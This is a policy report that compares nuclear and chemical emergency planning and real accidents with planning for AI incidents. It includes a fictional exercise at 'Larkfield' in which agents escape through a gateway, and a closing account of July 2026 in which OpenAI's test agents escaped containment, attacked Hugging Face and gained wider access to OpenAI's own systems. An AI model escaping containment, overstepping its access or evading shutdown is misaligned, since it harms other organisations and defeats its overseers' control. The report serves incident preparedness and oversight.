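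About 40 percent of the countries assessed had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents at home. This figure is a weaker measure of exercises, because a government can earn the rating by handling a real incident without having rehearsed one. The assessment could also have missed secret exercises. Still, the World Internet Conference lists cross-border exercises among the clearest gaps, and recommends that countries connect their specialist contacts and agree on response deadlines. It cites as a model Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization tested how countries would share information and move staff during a disease outbreak.

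### Larkfield's exercise

Larkfield's planners have written a two-hour exercise for a Thursday evening. The staff know the week but not the day. The scenario differs from the Saturday break-in, because the engineers have all heard about that one.

The agents in the exercise are harmless and run in a sealed copy of the test environment, so controllers can safely disable the automatic stop there while leaving it on in the real environment. The server company and the national cybersecurity agency have agreed to take real calls, and two employees in another room play everyone else. Every message begins with "exercise", and a code phrase ends the exercise at once if a real alarm goes off.

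The script has to stay secret from the agents too. Larkfield keeps it on a computer that no agent can access, because an agent that read the script could learn how staff plan to stop it.

| Time | Message from the controllers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The gateway log shows a completed connection to an unlisted address, and the automatic pause has failed | Declare an alert and order all agents to stop by 21:15 |
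| 21:20 | Thirty agents are still running, at least five minutes after the order | Declare a site area emergency by 21:35 and close the gateway by 21:40 |
| 21:45 | A hospital asks whether it should switch to its backup system | Give clear advice by 21:55 and leave the public service running |
| 22:00 | The server company finds a copy of the weights on a machine that a stranger is renting | Declare a general emergency by 22:15 and advise the 40 urgent customers by 22:30 |
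| 22:40 | A product manager wants the agents back on for a customer demonstration | Refuse, because only the chief executive and the head of security can approve a restart |

After each declaration, staff also have 15 minutes to notify the first group of contacts. They actually stop the agents and close the gateway, but the director only says which command she would use for the public service, just as nuclear exercises don't make residents leave their homes.

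Larkfield scores eight decisions: three declarations, three rounds of calls and two pieces of advice. On the first attempt, staff get six of the eight right. They declare the alert at 21:09 and the site area emergency at 21:28. They declare the general emergency at 22:21, six minutes late, because the director tried to reach the chief executive first, although the plan lets the director declare it alone. In the second round of calls, the number listed for the server company belongs to someone who left in the spring, and the company hears 22 minutes after the declaration.

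Then an evaluator reports that a controller had asked the engineer at 21:18, "Are you sure they've all stopped?" Nobody can know whether she would have noticed without that question, so the planners mark the site area emergency as a failure too. The final score is five out of eight, or 62.5 percent, and each of the three failures gets an owner and a deadline.

Even if the decisions were independent, the failure rate could still have been as high as 31 percent after eight correct decisions out of eight. Larkfield therefore adds a ten-minute drill every month for each of its 12 duty engineers. The engineer reads a page of unfamiliar log entries and chooses the emergency class. A year without errors would mean 144 correct answers and would lower the upper limit on the failure rate for that one decision to about 2 percent.

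## Revising the plan and judging whether it is adequate

Larkfield has assigned an owner and a deadline to each of its three failures, but this doesn't show that the corrections work. When people fail, nuclear regulators expect them to show that they have fixed the problem, and can withdraw approval of the plan if they don't.

### One finding, from exercise to retest

Suppose that in an exercise, officials in a county near a reactor take 25 minutes to sound the sirens instead of 15. Their procedure made them wait for a commissioner's signature, and the commissioner was travelling. The example is invented, but the steps that follow come from FEMA's regulation on off-site plans, eCFR's *Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* (1983):

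1. **Briefing.** Within 48 hours of the exercise, FEMA's regional administrator goes over the preliminary results with the participants and federal observers.
2. **Written notice.** FEMA promptly describes the deficiency to state officials in writing.
3. **Correction.** The state changes the plan, for example by letting the duty officer sound the sirens without a signature.
4. **Demonstration.** FEMA can require a remedial exercise, which tests only what went wrong, and decides who must take part.
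5. **Certification.** The regional administrator certifies to headquarters that the state has made the correction.

FEMA also discusses its evaluation at a meeting near the plant, which the public and the press may attend.

The demonstration matters most because a correction can fail too. For example, the duty officer may now have the authority to sound the sirens but not the password for the siren system, and nobody will discover that by reading the new procedure.

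### Changing a plan without weakening it

A plant's operator also revises its on-site plan, and a change that solves one problem may create another. Under § 50.54(q) of the federal regulations, the operator may change the plan without the NRC's approval only if its analysis shows that the plan will still meet the NRC's standards and be no less effective. A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform an emergency planning function, which the NRC defines as a capability or resource needed to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency. The operator must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before making such a change.

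An operator can therefore correct a phone number without prior approval, but it will probably need approval to go from two people who can estimate radiation doses on the night shift to one, even if one has always been enough in exercises.

The operator first judges whether a change to its plan needs permission, and must report the change within 30 days after it takes effect. A proposed rewrite of the rule, NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would remove the test of effectiveness and let plants make all these changes without prior approval, though they would still keep records for inspectors. Plants could then improve their plans faster, but inspectors would discover a harmful change only after it was in use.

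People who don't run the emergency programme must also review it, normally every 12 months. They examine the drills, the procedures and how well the plant works with state and local governments. An operator can extend the interval to 24 months if its performance justifies this. NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a guide revised in 2025, covers a method for doing so. However, a change in staff, procedures, equipment or facilities that could harm preparedness requires an earlier review.

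### Reasonable assurance and the plant's licence

FEMA approves an off-site plan if it finds "reasonable assurance that appropriate protective measures can be taken offsite" and judges that officials can carry the plan out. FEMA considers their procedures, training, staffing and equipment. Before the first approval, the state, the local governments and the plant must hold a full joint exercise, and residents must have a chance to ask questions at a public meeting. In September 2025 FEMA approved Michigan's plans for the area around the Palisades plant, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Greenlights Michigan's Nuke Plant Doomsday Plan*.

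Reasonable assurance has no numerical threshold, such as a 95 percent chance of a successful evacuation. This leaves a lot to FEMA's judgment, but a number would be hard to defend when a plant holds only four full exercises in eight years.

FEMA can reconsider its approval of a state's plan at any time, including when someone else brings it new information. If it finds the plan deficient, it must explain the deficiencies in writing to the governor and the NRC. The state then has four months to correct them or to submit an acceptable plan for correcting them, with a timetable it negotiates with FEMA. If the state misses the deadline, FEMA withdraws its approval and announces the withdrawal in the Federal Register and the largest local newspaper.

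Under a memorandum between the two agencies, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the NRC uses FEMA's findings when it decides on licences and enforcement. FEMA can't shut down an operating reactor, but the NRC can, and it can also issue fines and orders. If the NRC started its own four-month deadline only after FEMA's had expired, a reactor could run for eight months with an off-site plan that FEMA considered inadequate, unless the NRC acted sooner.

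### Investigating without punishing

The NRC both investigates and punishes, which gives a plant's staff a reason to be guarded. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can subpoena evidence but can't fine a company or otherwise punish anyone, and the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. It has investigated chemical accidents since 1998, according to CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. Its engineers and safety experts look for whatever could have prevented an accident, consult workers and others involved, and publish recommendations. This typically takes six months to a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

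Companies tend to adopt the board's guidance anyway, according to TribLive. Regulators may be slower. In November 2026 the board renewed a warning about remote isolation equipment, which lets staff close a valve from a safe distance. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) links this safety gap to three disasters in 2019. The board's recommendations to the EPA and the federal workplace-safety regulator had been open for more than two years.

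The board itself may not last. The president's budget proposed no money for it in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, after Congress gave it $14 million for the previous year. The House bill for 2027 would provide $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The board's funding was still unsettled on 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill. Early in 2026, the board had only two of its five members and no quorum, and both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

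An investigation board for AI could keep investigation separate from punishment, as the CSB does. It wouldn't have to be large, since the CSB has just over 40 employees. But it would need more secure funding than the CSB has, and a regulator required to answer its recommendations by a deadline.

### How often an AI plan needs testing

A reactor changes little in two years, so a two-yearly exercise tests roughly the same plant each time. AI models change much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. After *t* months at this rate, the length has grown by a factor of

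2^(*t*/3.6).

| Time between tests | Nuclear or chemical example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | | 1.2-fold |
| 3.6 months | | 2-fold |
| 1 year | Normal review of a nuclear plant's emergency programme | 10-fold |
| 2 years | Full nuclear exercise | 100-fold |
| 3 years | Longest interval under Seveso III | 1,000-fold |

Suppose a developer holds an exercise when its agents can complete tasks that take a person one hour. Two years later, at the rate of growth METR measured, they could complete tasks that take a person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. That rate could change, since METR measured it mainly on software tasks, and handling tasks a hundred times longer doesn't make agents a hundred times more dangerous. But an agent that can complete the longer tasks may find a way around a barrier that stopped the earlier one, so the old exercise is weak evidence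 that the barrier still works.

A developer would have to test its plan more than three times a year to keep the growth between tests to a doubling. That is manageable for a company whose exercise takes one evening and involves a few outsiders, but it would be a heavy burden for a county that has to mobilise its police and schools.

A fixed calendar would still miss sudden changes. If a developer tests its plan in January and gives its agents internet access in February, it may not find out until May that its automatic stop doesn't cover the new connection. Three kinds of event should therefore lead to a new test:

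- **A new model**, before its agents get access to tools.
- **New access** for existing agents, such as another outside service or broader permissions.
- **An incident or near-miss**, including one at another company that uses similar barriers.

Developers would need to define these events carefully. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's behaviour but not its name, so a company that retested only when it renamed a model would have missed it. Testing at release can also be too late. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the activity leading up to OpenAI's July incident began in May, while the main model involved was for internal use only.

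However, event-based testing can miss gradual decay. People leave, passwords expire and engineers forget what they practised, and none of this counts as an event. The nuclear rules set a maximum interval between programme reviews and call for an earlier review after a significant change. After a natural disaster, FEMA also decides whether to check again that the off-site plans provide reasonable assurance, according to an NRC procedure. An AI developer could set a maximum of four months between tests and test sooner after any of the three events. The extra tests could be as narrow as a remedial exercise, covering only the barriers and procedures that the change affects.

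### Who investigates an AI incident

A developer can run all these tests and still judge its own plan too leniently. In late July 2026, METR called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants the researchers to establish what the agents did, what in the models' training caused it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

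On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to examine the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The table compares the access they had with what METR had asked for in general.

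| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Analysis of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
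| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI limited the period to 26 June–13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

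Critics argue that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, especially since agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also object that the investigators relied on AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, because that model had taken part in the attack. Their most serious complaint is that the report was not independent, since OpenAI controlled both its editing and any future invitation.

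The investigators see it more favourably. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) calls OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. The company first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice and supplied far more transcripts when the team pointed out gaps. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

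That honest admission supports the critics' main point. An investigator who needs an invitation has to consider whether it will be invited again, while the Chemical Safety Board can issue a subpoena. The report is still valuable evidence of how the agents behaved, and much better than OpenAI's account alone, which, as Forlini notes, left out the prompt given to the agents. But the agreement kept the investigators from assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate, the kind of judgment FEMA and the NRC make about a nuclear plant.

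### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer won't be able to avoid the audit by not inviting an auditor, which is a clear improvement on the arrangement with METR.

The timing is weaker because, at METR's rate, the length of tasks models can complete will grow about twelvefold between December 2026 and the start of 2028, and tenfold between one audit and the next. So an annual audit can't replace a new test when a developer changes its model.

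Auditors also need a standard for judging a plan. Nuclear plans have the NRC's planning standards, but the federal guidance for AI developers sets no pass mark even for a drill. Without such a standard, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its emergency plan even if the plan was poor. Auditors would learn more by choosing an exercise scenario themselves and watching the night shift respond.

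### Larkfield corrects its plan

Larkfield's planners don't close a finding until someone outside the team that made the correction has seen it work:

| Failure in the exercise | Correction | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The director tried to reach the chief executive before declaring a general emergency | The first line of the procedure tells the director to declare without asking anyone | Each director declares one in a surprise drill while the chief executive is unreachable |
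| The number for the server company belonged to someone who had left | The list now has the company's 24-hour desk, and staff call every number monthly | The desk answers an unannounced call at 3 a.m. |
| A controller's question may have alerted the engineer that agents were still running | A screen shows how many agents are still running after a stop order | Another engineer notices without help when the controllers leave five agents running |

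The first two corrections work. In the third drill, the screen shows zero while five agents are still running, because it counts the stop commands sent instead of the agents that have stopped. The planners keep that finding open and fix the screen before they repeat the drill.

Larkfield has also adopted its own version of § 50.54(q). Engineers are tired of false alarms and want the gateway to declare an unusual event after 50 blocked connection attempts in an hour instead of 20. The planners check the logs from the Saturday break-in and find that the agents made 34 blocked attempts in the hour before they got out. Only the existing trigger would have caught them in time, so the change would make the plan less effective. The engineers would need approval from the head of security, who refuses and asks them to find out which harmless programs are causing the false alarms.

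## How emergency plans performed in real accidents

An exercise tests a plan against an imagined accident. A real accident also shows whether the planners prepared for the right kind of accident and whether anyone uses the plan.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They closed off the leak at 6:22. They declared a site emergency at 6:56, almost three hours after the pumps stopped, and a general emergency at 7:24. The plant's call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the office didn't respond until it opened at 7:45.

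The worst confusion came two days later, on Friday. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a day-by-day account on the website of the local watchdog group TMIA, describes how NRC officials heard of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem per hour. They didn't know whether someone had taken it on or off the site, at ground level or from a helicopter. They also wrongly believed that certain gas tanks had filled up and were releasing radiation. Without checking, they told Pennsylvania to evacuate people up to 10 miles downwind. The official who made the call apparently chose the distance himself.

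The NRC's chairman then told the governor that an evacuation was unnecessary. The governor advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, and around midday he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles, about 3,400 people, to leave. A telephone survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, or 39 percent of the population there, so roughly 140,000 of them left without being advised to.

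The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that none of the communities within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan, and that the county plans had no detailed arrangements for evacuation. Local officials did their most relevant planning during the accident. Over the weekend, they prepared to move as many as 650,000 people from within 20 miles. They never had to carry out that evacuation because little radiation escaped.

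Although a plan would not have made the Friday reading any clearer, it could have required someone to confirm it, designated who would advise the governor, and based the evacuation distance on a radiation dose.

### Bhopal and West

Even a prompt warning does little to help people who don't know what it means. Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, water reacted with methyl isocyanate in a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. More than 40 tons of toxic gas spread through the crowded streets nearby and killed more than 3,000 people in the immediate aftermath, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*. The equipment that could have stopped the release was not fully working.

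According to most accounts, which differ in detail, the plant's loud public siren sounded briefly around 1 a.m., when gas was already escaping. Staff then switched it off and left a quieter one on for the workers. The public siren didn't sound continuously until about 2 a.m. or later. Police who telephoned the plant in the meantime were reassured or got no useful answer.

Most residents didn't know what the plant stored or what to do if it leaked. Many had heard the siren before, when nothing serious had happened. Some ran downwind and stayed in the gas. Breathing through a wet cloth and moving across the wind would probably have saved many lives, and an off-site plan could have taught residents both at almost no cost.

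Eight months later, another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, released a cloud of chemicals at 9:24 a.m. The plant's alarm went off within 60 seconds, but the county's emergency office wasn't notified until 9:35. An eleven-minute delay is much better than an hour, but gas can reach nearby homes in less than eleven minutes.

In West, Texas, the firefighters didn't know the danger. Someone reported a fire at a fertiliser store there at 7:29 p.m. on 17 April 2013, and 22 minutes later about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of whom had gone there to help, and injured more than 260.

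The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2016 final report that the volunteer fire department had no plan for a fire at the site and no training for one involving ammonium nitrate. The company's accident scenario for the EPA was an ammonia gas leak, because the EPA's accident-prevention rules covered ammonia but not ammonium nitrate. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to state authorities under the right-to-know law passed after Bhopal, but nobody had used this information to write an instruction to keep back and evacuate the neighbourhood. The business had closed for the day, so the firefighters had nobody inside to rescue, and they had 22 minutes to withdraw.

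### Fukushima

Japan had plans, an emergency centre and regular drills when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The plans assumed an accident that would stay within about ten kilometres of a plant. The evacuation orders show how quickly this one outgrew them:

| Time | Order |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | The prefecture tells people within 2 km to leave |
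| 11 March, 21:23 | The national government extends this to 3 km, and tells people up to 10 km away to stay indoors |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuation to 10 km |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuation to 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 | People between 20 and 30 km away stay indoors |

Japan's government widened the evacuation radius around the Fukushima Daiichi plant from 3 to 20 kilometres in 21 hours, enlarging the area of the circle about 44-fold. Many families moved several times as a result, and some fled north-west into the path of the radioactive plume. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the 3-kilometre order came.

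The off-site centre, where national and local officials were supposed to manage the response together, stood about five kilometres from the reactors, inside the area that a severe accident would make unusable. The earthquake knocked out most of its communications, and many officials who should have worked there couldn't reach it. It also had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, so the staff abandoned it on 15 March.

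Authority also broke down. On the evening of 12 March, staff began pumping seawater into the first reactor, which cools a reactor but ruins it. A company executive at the prime minister's office telephoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because the prime minister hadn't yet approved it. Headquarters agreed with the executive. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then loudly ordered them to stop so that headquarters would hear him over the video link. He was right to keep cooling the reactor, but he had to deceive his own head office to do it, which shows that the plan hadn't settled who decides. The American rule on departing from a licence in an emergency is meant to prevent this kind of argument.

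The evacuation itself killed people. The commission counted at least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing facilities within 20 kilometres who had died by the end of March. At Futaba Hospital, about 4.5 kilometres from the plant, able-bodied patients left first, while many bedridden patients waited for days with few staff. One group then travelled about 230 kilometres by bus to a school gymnasium that had no medical equipment. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. Sheltering these patients until ambulances and hospital beds were ready would almost certainly have saved lives.

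The drills hadn't revealed any of this. According to the commission, they didn't include severe accidents or accidents combined with natural disasters, and had become largely a formality. In 2006 the nuclear regulator had also resisted aligning the planning zones with international guidance, partly because it feared alarming the public.

### Mississauga

The evacuation of Mississauga, a Canadian city next to Toronto, had gone far better. It was the largest peacetime evacuation in North America up to that time. Just before midnight on 10 November 1979, a freight train derailed in the city. Tank cars of propane exploded, and a damaged car carrying about 90 tons of chlorine began to leak. More than 200,000 people, including the patients of three hospitals, left over roughly the next 24 hours, and none of them died in the accident or the evacuation.

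The regional police already had a disaster manual with a guide to evacuation, and the regional government had a peacetime emergency plan. The commanders ordered the first evacuation within about two hours, before they knew how much chlorine was escaping, and extended it one area at a time as the wind changed. They let people return in stages, the last after almost six days.

The EPA's later worst-case method would give a distance of 14 miles for this much chlorine in a built-up area. A circle of that radius covers more than 600 square miles, about five times the area of Mississauga. The commanders based the evacuation on the wind direction, so they moved far fewer people and could still expand it.

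Luck helped a great deal. The accident happened on a weekend night, so families were together and the roads were clear, and the heat of the propane fire carried much of the chlorine high into the air.

### The nuclear plan at Taft

Bhopal and Mississauga suggest that warning and moving people is much the same job whatever the danger. If so, a plan for one kind of accident should help with another. The usual example is Taft, Louisiana, where a tank of acrolein, a poisonous and flammable liquid, exploded at a Union Carbide plant at 12:50 a.m. on 11 December 1982. Officials estimated that about 17,000 people left their homes. The Waterford nuclear plant was under construction nearby, and according to early reports, its emergency plan guided the evacuation.

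In *Evacuation Behavior*, a field study funded by FEMA, Quarantelli (1983) concluded that the nuclear plan had not been used in any meaningful sense. Officials used only one item from it, a plastic map overlay with circles at set distances, which they moved from the reactor to the chemical plant. They left the reactor's new sirens off because nobody had yet tested them in public, and the official who thought of using them didn't know how to turn them on. Instead, fire crews drove through the streets sounding their own sirens and knocked on doors.

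Officials in the neighbouring parish of St. John the Baptist had taken part in three practice evacuations for the reactor within a year, the latest four or five days before the explosion, but their director said they had used the hurricane plan. In *Chemical Explosion and Fire at Union Carbide on December 11, 1982*, a letter from the NRC to Waterford's owner, Eisenhut (1983) also attributes the evacuation to the two parishes' emergency plans, which covered many kinds of emergency.

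The planning that helped at Taft was mostly general. Earlier accidents had made small evacuations familiar, and a month before the explosion local responders had rehearsed their response to a chlorine release. When the nuclear plant's planners arrived, they found sound arrangements already in place for hurricanes and chemical accidents, and added a section on radiation. The nuclear plan gained more from this earlier preparation than it contributed to the response at Taft.

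The evacuation itself took about two hours, in the dark and in steady rain, and Quarantelli found no report of a traffic accident. The warning was much worse:

- **12:09 a.m.** The plant told the sheriff's office that a tank was overheating but under control. The officer had to ask which chemical was in it.
- **12:38.** The sheriff's office rang the plant, because residents were calling to ask about evacuation routes. Relatives who worked there had told them that workers were leaving.
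- **2:17.** After the explosion, the plant said there was no danger to the public.
- **4:22.** The plant manager recommended evacuating everyone within five miles, because five more tanks of acrolein near the fire might explode.

The recommendation came three and a half hours after the explosion. A second explosion at 3 a.m. would have caught thousands of people in bed, however well the parish had prepared. State troopers had been at the plant since 1:45, but the company kept them out of its meetings and left them with a public relations man. The company didn't tell officials what it feared, even though the plant had a working hotline to the parish's emergency centre, which staff tested every week.

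### The chemical fire at Nanticoke

Nanticoke, Pennsylvania, is a stronger example of nuclear planning helping in a chemical accident. At 12:30 a.m. on 24 March 1987, fire broke out in a metal-finishing works that held 29 hazardous substances, of which sulphuric acid was the greatest concern. Some 15,000 people left, including more than 250 hospital and nursing-home patients. Stambaugh investigated the response for the US Fire Administration in *Evacuation of Nanticoke, Pennsylvania Due to Metal Processing Plant Fire*.

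Firefighters had visited the plant a few months earlier and listed its chemicals. Twenty minutes after the first alarm, they were able to read the list to CHEMTREC, a national advice line for chemical emergencies, which told them to assume the worst. The mayor ordered the first part of the city to evacuate at 2:21 and extended the order in steps to the whole city by 3:42. The firefighters at West had done no such preparation.

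Local officials gave much of the credit to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which is in the same county. Since 1981 the county had run three full exercises for the reactor under federal evaluation and had practised medical evacuations in the years between. Residents received a brochure every year on what to do in a radiation emergency. When the county woke people with its network of 110 sirens, most wrongly assumed that something had happened at the reactor, but they knew to turn on the radio and leave.

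Officials also changed the nuclear plan's shelter locations. The plan used shelters more than ten miles from the reactor, which made no sense for a fire that could endanger people up to about two miles away, so they opened a school three miles from the city as a shelter.

The weak points were mostly tasks the county hadn't rehearsed with the agencies responsible. State and federal teams took most of the day to supply air readings. The state agency then announced on television that people could go home without first telling the county, which had to rush police out to direct traffic. Stambaugh recommends that these agencies join future drills. At the fire, 110 firefighters shared 20 sets of breathing equipment.

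Most of the praise comes from the officials who ran the response, and the report was written for an agency within FEMA, which promotes such exercises. Still, the report identifies specific actions that people had practised and then carried out during the response. At Taft, by contrast, St. Charles Parish had trained its responders in radiation terms and instruments but hadn't yet exercised the reactor's plan. Skills seem to transfer between industries more easily than written plans do.

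### What helps a large evacuation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Sandia National Laboratories to study evacuations in the United States. *Identification and Analysis of Factors Affecting Emergency Evacuations* (2005) found 230 evacuations of at least 1,000 people between January 1990 and June 2003. Natural disasters caused 58 percent of them, and none involved radiation. The researchers examined 50 in detail, choosing mostly large and complicated ones.

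They scored each evacuation by counting the areas in which something went wrong, out of seven:

- decision-making
- emergency communications
- notification of responders and officials
- the public's reaction
- traffic
- law enforcement
- people's return home

Sixteen evacuations had no problem area, 21 had one, eight had two and five had three or more. The researchers tested which factors were associated with a low score, before and after adjusting for the type of hazard. The figures below are *p*-values, which give the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if the factor made no difference. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

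| Factor linked to fewer problems | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Residents knew the warning methods | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Someone told residents door to door | 0.076 | 0.056 |
| Responders held regular drills | 0.080 | 0.139 |

Only the first result is convincing. The study's summary lists door-to-door notification as significant, but it narrowly misses the study's own cutoff for significance. The link with regular drills was weak and weakened further after adjustment. Some of the factors associated with worse evacuations, such as looting and traffic accidents, are close to being problems themselves, so it's no surprise that they raised the score. If researchers test many unrelated factors, about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

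The study can't show whether plans work, because 47 of the 50 communities had a written plan and all 50 trained their responders, leaving almost no communities without these measures for comparison. In interviews, however, officials said training and exercises had helped. They also praised cooperation between agencies, which was rated highly in 45 of the 50 cases.

People who left without being told to, as at Three Mile Island, caused less disruption than planners had feared. People left this way in 18 of the 50 cases and affected traffic in only five, all in Florida.

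An earlier survey, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of protective action risks*, more clearly supported practice. It collected 310 responses and listed an emergency plan, good communication, practice drills and defined authority as the keys to success. It also found that traffic jams were more likely when people came home than when they left, which fits what happened at Nanticoke.

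After Hurricane Katrina, the NRC sponsored a further study of 11 large evacuations between 1998 and 2007. Its investigators rated planning and performance in seven areas and found that better planning went with better performance. That link is plausible, but the same investigators rated both, and knowing that an evacuation failed may have made them judge its plan more harshly. The lowest ratings were for helping people with special needs, especially those living at home, for whom there was little planning. The investigators also concluded that the NRC's existing requirements dealt with most of the problems, a conclusion that favored the study's sponsor.

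### Fantasy documents

Some critics doubt that plans for the worst accidents are meant to work. The sociologist Lee Clarke makes this argument in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a book about plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills. He argues that organisations planning for a disaster they have never experienced produce "fantasy documents", plans that have no chance of succeeding but reassure the public, and the organisations themselves, that someone is in control.

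Clarke argues that emergency plans can do harm by reassuring people. Residents may accept a dangerous plant because they believe officials could evacuate them, and the officials may come to believe it too.

In its plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, the oil industry promised that equipment would reach an oil spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service for repairs, and help took more than twice that long to arrive.

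Defenders of emergency planning can reply that exercises evaluated by outsiders expose plans that exist only to reassure. An unannounced drill would have found the barge in minutes. Such a plan would also have trouble getting past FEMA and NRC evaluators for long.

Exercises test a plan well for the tasks they include, but much less well for accidents that nobody is willing to stage. Japan's drills didn't reveal that its plan was unrealistic, because the people who designed them also assumed that a severe accident wouldn't happen. Evaluators can check whether participants do what a scenario requires, but someone also has to ask whether the scenario is too easy, and the operator and its regulator may both prefer not to. No exercise has shown that a city could evacuate during a real meltdown, because residents don't leave their homes for exercises.

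Clarke's criticism therefore applies to parts of plans more than to whole plans. The sirens in Taft's plan fit the criticism, but its arrangements for opening schools as shelters worked within half an hour. Planners can test a plan by asking when someone last saw each promise in it kept, and under what conditions.

### Comparing accidents that nobody can repeat

Nobody can run the same accident twice, once with a plan and once without. Severe accidents are also too rare for statistics to make up for this. Take the seven accidents described at length here. Four happened in places with substantial plans (Fukushima, Mississauga, Taft and Nanticoke), and three of those four evacuations went well. None of the other three responses did. If plans made no difference, the three successes would all fall among the four planned cases with probability

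C(4,3) / C(7,3) = 4/35 ≈ 11 percent,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. That would be weak evidence even if someone had picked the seven at random. In fact people remember these accidents because they went very badly or very well. The successes were also easier tests, because at Mississauga, Taft and Nanticoke the toxic cloud turned out to be less dangerous than officials had feared.

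A better method is to compare people who went through the same accident with different preparation. Nomura and colleagues (2013) did this for five nursing homes that evacuated after Fukushima. Over the following year, residents died at about 2.7 times the previous rate, but the increase varied greatly between homes, and one home had no increase. The researchers linked the difference to how carefully staff had arranged care during the journey and at the destination.

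In a second study, Nomura and colleagues (2016) compared residents who evacuated with residents of homes that stayed put. Residents in the first, hurried evacuation had more than three times the risk of death of those who stayed. The study covered few homes, and some residents may have been frailer to begin with. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that preparation saves lives in a real accident, though the evidence is about preparing beds, medicines and ambulances rather than the size of a zone.

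## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test of response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their containment environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the test.

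OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in July. OpenAI has since been adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, in which agents act against their developer's intentions, so the plan apparently lacked one at the time. The fertiliser company at West had likewise planned for a chemical other than the one that exploded.

Almost everything known about the response comes from the two companies. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the outside investigation by METR (2026) did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

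### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unofficial message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security incident, take the affected internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
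| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The agents' activity at Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, while agents gain wider access to its systems for several more hours |
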